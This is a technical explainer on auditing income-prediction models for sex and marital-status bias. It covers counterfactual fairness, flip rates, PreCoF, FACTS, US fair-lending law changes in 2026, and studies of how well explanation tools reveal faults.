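$$P\bigl(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\bigr)$$

*A* is the protected attribute, here sex, with actual value *a* and alternative value *a′*. *X* is the rest of the person's record, and *Ŷ* is the prediction. *U* is everything about the person that the graph doesn't explain, such as a preference for long hours. The arrow in the subscript means that the analyst sets sex to the value shown and recalculates everything that depends on it. The equation requires each prediction to have the same probability under both values of sex.

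*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation, which comes from Judea Pearl. The analyst infers *U* from the person's record, changes the protected attribute, and recalculates the other attributes while holding the inferred *U* fixed.

For example, take an invented model that gives a score of

$$0.2+0.3\times\text{married}+0.01\times(\text{hours}-40)$$

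where "married" is 1 or 0. An unmarried woman who works 36 hours gets 0.16. The model has no sex column, so editing sex does nothing.

Suppose that women work 38 hours on average and men 44, and that a person's difference from the average would stay the same if their sex changed. The woman works 36 hours, two less than the average woman, so as a man she would work 42. In Adult, 15% of women and 61% of men are married. If every married woman would also be married as a man, then out of 100 women, 46 of the 85 who are unmarried would be married as men. Her chance of being married as a man is therefore 54%.

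As a man, she would score 0.22 if unmarried and 0.52 if married. Only the married score exceeds the 0.5 threshold, so her chance of a high-income prediction rises from zero to 54%. The model is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it passes the simpler test of changing only her sex.

Kusner and colleagues also showed that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only inputs that the protected attribute doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. In this graph, that rules out marital status and hours but allows age. A model restricted to such inputs may predict poorly.

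### Which paths are acceptable

Every path from sex to the prediction counts under counterfactual fairness, but many people would object to some paths and accept others. An employer might consider it fair to pay more for longer hours even if men work longer on average. Someone else might object because women often work fewer paid hours so that they can care for children.

The hypothetical woman's result depends on this choice. In the table, the change of sex takes effect only along the paths that a reviewer rejects, and the other attributes keep their recorded values.

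| Paths the reviewer rejects | Hours | Marital status | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | 36 | unmarried | 0.16 | low |
| Direct path and hours | 42 | unmarried | 0.22 | low |
| Direct path and marital status | 36 | 54% chance of married | 0.16 or 0.46 | low |
| All paths | 42 | 54% chance of married | 0.22 or 0.52 | 54% chance of high |

Only a reviewer who rejects all the paths finds that her prediction could change. But the effect along the marriage path still raises her score by 0.16 on average, so an investigator should compare scores as well as predictions.

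Ghai and Mueller recount a well-known case in which Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, but women tended to apply to more competitive departments. After allowing for this, researchers found a small bias in favour of women. Someone who thinks that earlier discrimination steered women towards those departments could still object to sex affecting admission through the choice of department.

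Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along paths judged unacceptable, and limit that effect when training models. They drew a graph for Adult and rejected the direct path from gender to income and the paths through marital status. Ghai and Mueller, working with the same dataset, also rejected the effect of gender on working hours, although they accepted the effect of hours on income. The two pairs of researchers disagree about values as much as evidence.

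*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) applies the same idea to individual decisions. Chiappa considers a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person's sex differed only along the unfair paths. The method corrects the affected attributes when it makes a prediction. For the unmarried woman, it could adjust the information from her marital status while keeping her actual hours.

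Marriage may also affect how many hours people work, which would add a path from sex to income through both marital status and hours. A reviewer who rejects marital status but accepts hours has to decide separately whether to accept this path.

### Letting a change carry through

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots*, build this reasoning into a plot. The investigator supplies a causal model of the inputs, then:

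1. Sets the chosen attribute to the same value for everyone.
2. Uses the causal model to recalculate the attributes that it affects.
3. Runs the prediction model on the recalculated records and averages the scores.
4. Repeats this for each value of the attribute.

The result is a total dependence plot. Loftus and colleagues prove that a partial-dependence plot shows only direct dependence, the effect of changing one input while the others stay at their recorded values. Sex can therefore have a large effect through marriage even when its partial-dependence plot is flat.

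The total effect and the partial-dependence plot can even point in opposite directions. In their example, school funding is 2*P*³, where *P* is parental income, and a graduate's starting salary is funding minus *P*². Ignoring random variation, raising *P* from 1 to 1.5 raises the salary from 1 to 4.5, because funding rises too. If funding stays at 2, the salary falls from 1 to −0.25. They found a similar reversal in real protein measurements from human cells. One protein's total effect on a model's predictions was positive, but its partial-dependence plot sloped downwards.

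The method also works for an attribute that isn't an input to the income model, as long as the causal model includes it. An investigator can plot sex even if the developer removed that column. For the invented woman, the bar for "female" would be 0.16 and the bar for "male" would be 0.38, the average over her chances of being married.

A wrong causal model gives a misleading plot, so Loftus and colleagues suggest using several models and showing the range of results. For the Adult dataset, the investigator should include a model without the doubtful arrow from sex to marital status. In that model, changing the invented woman's sex to male would leave marital status as unmarried and give a score of 0.22, so most of the increase to 0.38 depends on that arrow.

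### Matching men with women

De Lara and colleagues offer a method for investigators who don't have a causal model. They note that changing only someone's sex often creates an unusual person. For example, a typical man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg becomes a woman with the same height and weight. Their method instead pairs men's records with women's so that the men's counterparts, taken together, have the same mix of attributes as the women in the data.

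Many pairings meet this condition, including completely random ones. Optimal transport chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference between partners:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}c(x_i,x'_j)\,\pi_{ij}$$

The term *c* measures how much man *i* and woman *j* differ, and π is the weight of that pair. The weights for each of the *n* men sum to 1/*n*, and those for each of the *m* women sum to 1/*m*. If hours were the only attribute, a man at the 80th percentile of men's hours would get a counterpart at the 80th percentile of women's hours. A man can have several counterparts with different weights, which is unavoidable when the groups differ in size.

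On Adult, this pairing would change many people's marital status. At most 15 of every 61 husbands could be paired with a wife, so at least three quarters would get a counterpart who isn't a wife. Running the model on each pair would show how much the scores change when marital status changes along with sex.

De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the same counterparts as certain causal models, including common linear ones. But the method uses what the data show about the other sex in place of what would happen if a person's sex changed. That is a poor substitute in Adult, where the shortage of wives comes largely from selection. The result also depends on the cost function, so the investigator again has to decide how many years of age equal a change of occupation. The calculation is also demanding, since a full table of weights for Adult's 32,650 men and 16,192 women would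 have about 529 million entries, although most would be zero.

### Can sex change while everything else stays the same?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the question itself. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that a causal graph treats sex as a separate cause of traits such as occupation or family role, but that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. If so, nobody can change a person's sex in the graph and then observe those effects, because the change would already include them.

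The relationship column offers a simple example because being a woman is part of what the word "wife" means. It doesn't cause a married person to become a wife in the way that it might cause an employer to offer lower pay. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a broader claim about social expectations and roles, which is harder to settle from definitions.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that a counterfactual about race or sex has no clear meaning until someone explains what the category is and which alternative world to consider. A woman who had been male from birth might have had a different education and career, while a woman whose employer merely believed she was a man would have the same past. These cases could give very different answers, and an analyst cannot use a formula to choose between them.

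One reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives instead of the person. Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed this in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. For example, researchers can send employers job applications that are identical except for a man's or woman's name. The equivalent for a model is to edit the sex column, which raises no puzzle about identity because the model receives only the record. However, this edit tests only the direct path, so it misses any discrimination through marital status.

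Loftus and colleagues point out that a causal explanation requires causal assumptions. Drawing them as a graph at least lets other people criticise them. This answers the complaint that the assumptions are uncertain, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that an arrow is the wrong way to represent the relationship. Transport-based counterparts avoid this objection if the investigator presents them only as comparable men and women, but not if someone describes a counterpart as the same person with a different sex.

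The objection is therefore strongest against statements about what a particular woman would have received as a man. It does not affect the findings that a model gives men higher scores and that removing marital status roughly halves the difference. It is also weaker for marital status, because one can observe what changes when people marry or divorce.

### Marital status in US credit law

For a lender in the United States, marital status matters even if it doesn't predict sex, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of either. Miroshnikov and colleagues list marital status among the protected attributes, yet kept it in their Adult model, where it was one of the three most important inputs. This does no harm in a demonstration, but a lender that used such a model would be scoring applicants differently because of their marital status.

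Proxies matter legally when a lender uses attributes that the Act doesn't protect, such as occupation or working hours. Until 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test" for what lawyers call disparate-impact liability. A policy could be unlawful if it had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the 2026 change, traces the test to 1977 in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

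The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the test on 22 April 2026. The new rule also states that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and notes that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

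The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a lawsuit against the rule in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center, which published that announcement, represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. The suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

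If a lender's model uses marital status directly, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on marital-status discrimination still applies. If the lender removes marital status and men still score higher because of occupation and hours worked, the CFPB no longer treats that difference alone as a violation, though a court might.

Lenders may also use proxies to look for discrimination. Outside mortgage lending, the law generally bars them from collecting applicants' race, so compliance staff estimate it from surnames and addresses. Miroshnikov and colleagues explain that these staff may use the estimates to check a model, but must not share them with the people who build it.

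## Measuring a suspected bias across the whole dataset

If changing one person's marital status flips the prediction, the model uses marital status, but the flip doesn't show how many people the effect reaches or whether it usually favours married people. Flips are also easy to find near the threshold, so a long enough search can turn up a case to support nearly any suspicion. Goethals and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset and found 13 women it would have classed as high-income if they were men, and one man it would have classed as high-income if he were a woman. His case alone would suggest that the model favours women, which is the opposite of the general pattern.

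### From one case to a flip rate

The flip rate is the share of people whose prediction changes when an investigator edits a given attribute. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced a version of this measure and Themis, a program that generates records, edits them and counts the flips.

They also showed why comparing groups can't replace it. For one decision tree, trained on Adult and designed to treat men and women equally, the shares of men and women with high-income predictions differed by only 0.52 percentage points, yet changing the sex in each record flipped 11.27% of the predictions. Themis generates its records at random, so the men and women it tests are alike on average in everything else. The two figures therefore imply that about 5.9% of records flipped in one direction and 5.4% in the other, and these flips nearly cancel out when only the groups are compared.

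For marital status, the measurement takes five steps:

1. Write down the hypothesis before running the model, for example that more people get a high-income prediction only as married than only as unmarried.
2. Fix the edit. Each person gets a married and an unmarried version, with marital status and relationship changed together as before.
3. Apply it to held-out records, meaning records that nobody used to train or tune the model.
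4. Count the people who get a high-income prediction only in the married version and those who get one only in the unmarried version. Report each as a share of everyone tested, with a confidence interval.
5. Do the same for an attribute that should not matter.

Held-out records are necessary because a flexible model can fit its training records so closely that flips among them are not typical of flips among new people. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies how the resources an audit needs depend on what the auditor can see, and it uses the held-out part of Adult for its audits.

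However, a random split of Adult may not keep the two parts separate. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) dropped the survey weight and the numerical education column, then deleted duplicates, which reduced the dataset from 32,562 records to 26,904. About one record in six was a repeat, so a random split would put copies of some records in both parts. The investigator should keep identical records in the same part.

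Real records also give a more meaningful rate than generated ones. *FairLay-ML* (2023), a paper about a fairness-debugging tool, points out that the uniform random records from Themis are unlikely to represent the real population. Galhotra and colleagues had already argued that real records can hide discrimination that other inputs would expose. Generated records are therefore useful for testing whether a program can discriminate at all, and held-out records for estimating how many people the discrimination affects.

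For a flip rate *p* among *n* people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Themis uses the same formula to determine when it has tested enough records. The interval accounts only for chance in which people were sampled, not for differences between training runs.

The best control is a column that the developer fills at random with A or B before training. It has no real relationship to income, so any flips from changing it come from noise that the model has learned. An outside auditor who can't retrain the model could edit the survey weight instead, if the model uses it, though that column may partly reflect Hispanic origin.

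The table shows invented results for 1,000 held-out people. The sex edit also swaps Husband and Wife.

| Edit | High income only in the first version | High income only in the second version | Total flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married / unmarried | 184 people, 18.4% (16.0–20.8%) | 12 people, 1.2% (0.5–1.9%) | 19.6% |
| Man / woman | 31 people, 3.1% (2.0–4.2%) | 22 people, 2.2% (1.3–3.1%) | 5.3% |
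| Random column, A / B | 14 people, 1.4% (0.7–2.1%) | 11 people, 1.1% (0.5–1.7%) | 2.5% |

Changing marital status flips eight times as many predictions as changing the random column, and nearly all the flips favour the married version. Changing sex flips about twice as many predictions as changing the random column, so the model probably uses sex. But those 53 flips split 31 to 22, and 53 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in four, so these results do not show that the model favours men overall.

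The investigator would need about 5,800 people to narrow the first interval from ±2.4 points to ±1 point. Adult's test set has 16,281 records, which is enough.

The control should have as many values as the attribute under test. Galhotra and colleagues count a record as flipped if any other value changes its prediction, so marital status has six chances to flip a record and sex has only one. On Adult, they report marital-status flip rates between 7.9% and 36.1% for five of their 12 models. For another model, they report 98.1% for country and race together, but with 41 countries and five races, a record has up to 204 chances to flip. They also trained the models on equal numbers of high and low earners, so these rates are a poor guide to how often predictions would flip in a model trained on the full dataset.

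### Errors caused by the edit itself

A count of flips is only as reliable as the edit that produces them. In *FairLay-ML*, a later paper on the same tool, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) measured how often changing only the sex column gives the wrong answer on Adult. They generated test cases, picked 100 at random and examined each by hand, changing any other attributes that needed to change along with sex.

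In one case, the model predicted a high income for a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was listed as a husband. Changing his sex to female flipped the prediction to low income, which looked like discrimination. When the researchers also changed Husband to Wife, the prediction returned to high income, so they counted the original flip as a false positive.

The simple edit had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. These percentages fit 10 false alarms among 49 harmless cases and 14 missed cases among 51 discriminatory ones. If those counts are right, the simple edit flagged 47 cases and the corrected edit 51. The totals are close because the false alarms largely offset the missed cases, but the simple edit was wrong about 24 of the 100 people. A simple edit could thus give a reasonable overall rate and still be a poor way to identify the people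 affected. Each error rate is based on only about 50 cases, so the plausible ranges are wide, roughly 9–32% for false positives and 15–40% for false negatives. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of what a natural record looks like.

People might disagree about whether two records are comparable. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to change a man's record with a high-income prediction into that of a comparable woman with a low-income prediction, and nine succeeded. In 12 reviews of these records, other students always judged the woman realistic, but in half of them they judged her no longer similar enough to the man. Some students thought that a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife.

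US discrimination law has a similar difficulty. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* describes a test that asks whether an employer treated a "similarly situated" person better, and quotes a federal appeals court that was still asking in 2019 how similar the two people must be. Since there is no agreed answer, an investigator should choose the edit before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily keep trying edits until one gave the expected rate.

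### Which attributes flip predictions for women and for men

PreCoF, a method from Goethals and colleagues, is used to find the attributes behind a difference between groups. It separates explicit bias, in which the model uses the sensitive attribute directly, from implicit bias, in which a seemingly neutral attribute puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. The 14 people whose predictions flipped when only their sex was changed are cases of explicit bias. The 13-to-one split among them is unlikely to be due to chance, because more men than women had low-income predictions. But 14 people are a very small share of a test set drawn from Adult.

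To look for implicit bias, the researchers retrained their model, a random forest, without the sex column. For each person with a low-income prediction, they changed one attribute at a time and noted whether the prediction flipped. They tried ten or so values spread across the range of each numerical attribute, and up to ten common values of each categorical one. For each attribute *j*, they then calculated

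$$\mathrm{PreCoF}(j)=\mathrm{CoF}(j,\text{women})-\mathrm{CoF}(j,\text{men})$$

where CoF is the share of people in a group with low-income predictions whose prediction flips when only attribute *j* changes. If a change of height would get all 100 rejected women hired but only 10 of 100 rejected men, height has a PreCoF of 90 percentage points.

On Adult, marital status had the highest PreCoF. The changes that most favoured women over men in this comparison were to Married-civ-spouse and, in the relationship column, to Husband. Since no woman in the data is a husband, changing a woman's relationship to Husband creates an unrealistic record. Goethals and colleagues deliberately allow such changes. If all the men in a hiring dataset were tall and all the women short, a method restricted to realistic records could never reveal that a woman would have been hired if she were taller.

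The PreCoF for marital status also depends on how many men and women are married. Suppose marriage would flip the prediction for 20% of unmarried people, whatever their sex. If 85% of the women with low-income predictions were unmarried but only 45% of the men, CoF would be 17% for women and 9% for men. This 8-point difference would arise even though the model treated unmarried men and women identically. It would still count as implicit bias under Goethals and colleagues' definition, because a model that rewards marriage disadvantages the group with fewer married members.

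Removing the attribute with the highest PreCoF had little effect on Adult:

| Attributes removed | Men with high-income predictions | Women with high-income predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 7.3% | 86.28% |
| Sex | 24.2% | 7.1% | 86.23% |
| Sex and marital status | 23.6% | 6.8% | 86.30% |

The gap stayed at about 17 points throughout, probably because the relationship column remained in the data.

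### How hard it is to get a favourable prediction

Comparing only unmarried people avoids the problem of unequal marriage rates. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) makes such comparisons with a method called FACTS, which searches for subgroups in which women and men need different changes to obtain a favourable prediction, or in which one group needs harder changes than the other.

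Earlier methods measured burden, the average cost of the change that each person in a group needs. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, describes burden and PreCoF as two ways of using counterfactuals to study unfairness. Kavouras and colleagues object that an average can mislead. In their example, an invented promotion system rejects five employees of each of two races. The average cost is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, so the second seems worse off, but one employee's cost of 6 raises its average. If changes with a cost above 2 are unrealistic, 80% of the second group can still get promoted, compared with 60% of the first.

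FACTS works in four steps:

1. Find combinations of attributes that are common among both the men and the women with unfavourable predictions. Each combination defines a subgroup.
2. Collect combinations that are common among people with favourable predictions. These serve as candidate changes.
3. Apply each suitable change to everyone in a subgroup and calculate its effectiveness, the share of people whose prediction flips, separately for men and women.
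4. Rank the subgroups by how much the results differ between the sexes.

All members of a subgroup start with the same values for the attributes that change, so a given change has the same weight for everyone, and the comparison is less sensitive to the choice of weights. For the Adult dataset, the researchers used weights of 5 each for marital status and relationship, 4 for occupation and 10 for age, and described them as only indicative. Getting married changes both marital status and relationship, so its total weight is 10.

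Under one of its fairness definitions, FACTS compares the smallest changes that flip the prediction for at least 70% of the men and 70% of the women in a subgroup. By this definition, one of the most unfairly treated subgroups in Adult was white people in their forties who had never married and lived outside a family. Changing the marital-status and relationship columns to married flipped the prediction for 70.49% of the women, but no change reached 70% for the men, so FACTS reported an infinite bias against men.

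The infinite score comes from the 70% cut-off. Another score for the same subgroup shows an 11-point gap in effectiveness, which suggests that the change worked for about 59% of the men. Four of the ten scores calculated for this subgroup show no unfairness. The sample is also small. The 70.49% is consistent with 43 out of 61 women, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 82%. FACTS ranked more than 10,000 subgroups, so some would show gaps of this size by chance. An investigator who finds a suspicious subgroup this way should retest it on records not used in the search.

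The result shows that marriage had a large effect in this model, since changing the two columns flipped well over half the predictions for both sexes. It is poor evidence that the effect differs between men and women. The model was a logistic regression, so within a subgroup the same change adds the same amount to everyone's weighted sum. The share of predictions flipped can differ between the sexes only because one sex starts closer to the threshold.

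The gap was larger among people in their forties who work in sales, but a difference in starting points may also explain it. Changing to an executive or managerial job flipped the prediction for 39.74% of the men, while the highest rate for women was about 32 percentage points lower. This subgroup includes both married and unmarried people, and the men may have started closer to the threshold because more of them were married.

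PreCoF is affected in the same way. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, Goethals and colleagues found that changing any attribute flipped predictions more often for defendants who were not African-American. Among defendants with unfavourable predictions, those who were not African-American were closer to the threshold, so any change was more likely to flip their prediction.

### Checking whether counterfactuals look like the other group

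In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) set out to test models that have no sensitive attributes to edit. They removed sex and marital status from the Adult dataset and trained models to predict income. They then trained a second classifier to guess the removed attribute from the remaining columns.

For each person with a low-income prediction, they generated 100 counterfactuals with DiCE and gave them to the second classifier. If a woman's record looked female but her counterfactuals looked male, they took this as a warning that she would need to resemble a man to get a high-income prediction. Their metric, called counterfactual flips, is the share of a person's *k* counterfactuals that the second classifier assigns to the other group:

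$$\mathrm{CFlips}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_s(c_i)\neq f_s(x)\bigr]$$

Here *f*ₛ is the second classifier, *c*ᵢ is one of the counterfactuals, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged the metric within each group and compared the averages. This metric differs from the flip rate because it measures changes in the guess about the person's group.

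They used 4,523 held-out records to test seven ordinary models and three designed to reduce bias. The table gives the gaps in counterfactual flips between women and men, and between unmarried and married people. It covers counterfactuals constructed by a genetic search and those taken from real records.

| Model | Women and men, constructed | Women and men, real | Unmarried and married, constructed | Unmarried and married, real |
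|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary models | 67–74 points | 76–79 points | 83–96 points | 89–96 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 8 points | 54 points | 15 points | 33 points |
| Fair classification | 39 points | 36 points | 39 points | 97 points |

The gaps for marital status are very large even though the models had no marital-status column. The data still included the relationship column, and the second classifier used it and the other attributes to identify married people with 98% accuracy.

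But much of the gap would appear whatever the model relied on. About 85% of the people in Adult with the high-income label are men, and about 85% live with a civilian spouse. If each counterfactual were drawn at random from this group, sex would change for 85% of the women and 15% of the men, a gap of 70 points. The results for sex are close to this. The gap for marital status is larger, but much of it probably has the same cause. A useful control would replace each counterfactual with a random person predicted to have a high income and measure how far the metric falls.

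The metric also depends on the second classifier. Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the test with only six attributes, after removing relationship and other attributes correlated with sensitive ones. The second classifiers' accuracy for marital status dropped to between 66% and 69%, compared with 52% for labelling everyone unmarried. With such weak classifiers, the results became erratic. For a logistic regression, the gap between women and men in constructed counterfactuals was 86 points with one choice of second classifier and 40 with another. With the fuller set of attributes, that choice changed the gap by less than a point.

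The same counterfactuals can help locate proxies. For each attribute, the researchers correlated the size of the change with the change in the second classifier's probability that the person was male. In the version with six attributes, longer working hours raised that probability and a clerical job lowered it. The researchers recommend at least 20 counterfactuals per person for stable results.

### What equal flip rates do not show

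Suppose the marriage edit flips 15% of predictions for men and 15% for women. The model could still wrongly predict low incomes for 30% of high-income men and 60% of high-income women, because the flip rate is calculated without using people's actual incomes.

A model can have a flip rate of zero and still predict high incomes for very different shares of married and unmarried people. Cornacchia and colleagues' boosted-tree model with six attributes had neither a marital-status nor a relationship column, so the marriage edit could not change any prediction. Yet the shares of married and unmarried people with high-income predictions differed by 17 percentage points. Among people with the high-income label, the shares of each group that the model identified correctly differed by 6 points. With the fuller set of attributes, the same kind of model had gaps of 36 and 29 points, respectively.

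A flip rate also cannot reveal a difference that is already in the labels. In Cornacchia and colleagues' data, married people had the high-income label 38 points more often than unmarried people. The gap in the fuller model's predictions was about the same, at 36 points, so the model mostly reproduced the difference in the labels. A high flip rate could therefore come from labels that count a spouse's salary. Galhotra and colleagues' test doesn't need correct answers, which they consider an advantage because anyone can run it on any program. However, this also means the test cannot detect wrong answers in the training data.

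Direct and indirect effects can also work in opposite directions. In a dataset of student grades, Goethals and colleagues found three boys whom the model would have predicted to score above average if they had been girls, but no girls whose predictions would have improved in the same way if they had been boys. Yet the model gave girls fewer favourable predictions overall, because more of them attended a school with lower average grades. When the researchers removed sex from the data, this gap grew from 4 to 11 points. Looking only at the students whose predictions changed with their sex would have suggested that the model was biased against boys.

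An investigator should report the flip rates together with each group's share of high-income predictions, error rate and share of high-income labels. If these measures disagree, the next step is to find which attributes and labels account for the difference.

### Newer census data and language models

Recent audits often use ACSIncome, which Ding and colleagues built from American Community Survey data to replace Adult. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* compares men and women in the 2018 California data and in Adult, both for auditors who see only decisions and for those who see scores. An auditor can calculate a flip rate from decisions alone, but needs scores to measure how far the marriage edit moves people whose predictions do not flip.

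*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) used the same Californian data to test language models that had not been trained on the task. It turned each record into text, asked a question with two possible answers, and scored the person by the difference between the model's internal values for the two answer words. A model with 4 billion parameters ranked a random high-income person above a random low-income one 85% of the time, and one with 24 billion parameters did so 88% of the time. Models trained on the census records reached about 90%. The smaller language model predicted a high income for 52.5% of people, although only 41.0% had one.

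The main question was whether the same model gives the same decisions on different computers. Across four tasks and 204,204 decisions, a faster but less exact way of multiplying numbers changed about 40 of the smaller model's decisions, far below any flip rate worth reporting. More aggressive rounding had a much larger effect, raising the share of people the larger model selected in an employment-prediction task from 45% to 54%. If an investigator ran the married records on one system and the unmarried records on another, such changes could easily be mistaken for an effect of marriage. Both versions of each record should therefore go through the same system with the same settings.

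The rounding also changed the result of a fairness test from fail to pass. It reduced the gap between the shares of men and women selected from 5.7 to 4.2 points, and the limit was 5. Whenever a setting changed the verdict at the chosen thresholds, the confidence interval already included the limit. Reporting the gap and its interval would be less misleading than reporting only the verdict.

These audits compare groups by sex or race, and a flip test for marital status would be a natural addition. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) covers commercial models that outsiders can use but not inspect, and presents the income question as a choice between A and B. An investigator could pose that question twice for each person, changing only the words that describe marriage and family. The study also prompts the language model to predict a person's sex from the record and a stated income,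 much as Cornacchia and colleagues' second classifier does from the record alone.

A marriage effect in a language model not trained on census labels would need a different explanation from the one in Adult. Such a model has not learned directly from couples' joint incomes, although its training text may include copies of the Adult dataset. It may instead have learned to associate marriage with income from what people write. On ACSIncome, the investigator could compare the language model with a model trained on the survey's labels. If marriage raised the language model's predictions much more often, the census labels would not account for the difference.

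## How often inspection finds real faults, and what it misses

The published evidence does not show how often inspection with counterfactuals and partial-dependence plots finds real faults. It consists mostly of a few success stories, experiments with planted faults and studies of how people react to explanations.

### Three cases from the What-If Tool

Wexler and colleagues describe three cases in which people found something unexpected with the What-If Tool. In the first, a researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how attributes affected a deployed model. The researcher loaded 2,000 random test records, edited some by hand and looked at the curves for individual records. One attribute, which the researcher had expected to have a large effect, had a flat curve for every record examined. Because these were not average curves, opposite effects cancelling out could not explain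 the flatness. A programming error had kept the attribute from reaching the deployed model, and nobody had noticed for some time.

The second case concerned a model that predicts a patient's health measurement from an earlier one. A software engineer compared two versions and saw that the older one nearly always predicted higher values. In the older version's training data, the later measurement was almost always higher than the earlier one, which was not true of the newer data. The code that prepared the older dataset had swapped the first and last measurements. The error figures had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data, so "the model was just solving a different problem," as the engineer put it. The engineer found the fault by comparing the models and their datasets, without a counterfactual or a partial-dependence plot.

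In the third case, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 150,000 records of police stops in Boston from 2011 to 2015. They trained a linear model to predict whether officers searched or frisked the person stopped. The students expected age, gender and race to matter, and all three did. But for many records, apart from the date and time, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer's identity. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input, although they had not planned to study the officers.

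The tool's distance formula probably exaggerated this result, because a mismatch adds very little distance in a column with hundreds of values. With 500 equally active officers, a different officer would add only 0.002, so the search would choose a record with another officer long before one with a person of another race. The date and time were also inputs to the model, so to be sure the officer's identity caused the flip, the students needed to copy it, and nothing else, into the original record. If the prediction still flipped, the model relied on the officer's identity, although that might stand in for something missing from the records, such as a special assignment.

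These cases show that the tool can help people find serious faults, but the tool's developers chose the cases. No comparison group examined the same models by other means, and there is no count of users who found nothing or raised a false alarm. Wexler and colleagues also tested the tool with four teams and eight individuals at their company, and held a workshop for more than 70 people. Those sessions were meant to improve the design, not to measure how many faults people found.

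In the first two cases, the users also knew enough to recognise that something was wrong. The researcher expected the attribute to matter, and the engineer did not expect measurements to rise in nearly every patient.

### Faults that the inspector does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. They planted spurious signals in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. One signal was a hospital tag pasted onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

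To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction changed to the linked category. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. They then tested three types of explanation:

- Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction.
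- Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew what to look for, the first two types could reveal the tag and the stripes but were much less reliable for the blur. Feature attribution also produced false alarms. On the dog photographs, the researchers measured how closely the highlighted area matched the tag, on a scale where values above 0.75 mean high similarity. The four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it.

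They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
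|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the spurious model without a warning. The explanations may still have helped a little, because people who saw feature attributions or concept activations gave it a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw only predictions. With a warning, only the people who saw concept activations rejected it.

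*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may reveal spurious relationships that nobody suspected.

None of this work tested counterfactuals or partial-dependence plots, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that their results may not extend beyond images. Their check for spurious models is a kind of flip rate, and it works well once investigators know what to change. Finding what to change is easier in the Adult dataset, where they can try each of the 14 columns in turn, than in images, where a blurred background has no column. But the Adult dataset also has no column for a spouse's salary, so this search would not test it directly.

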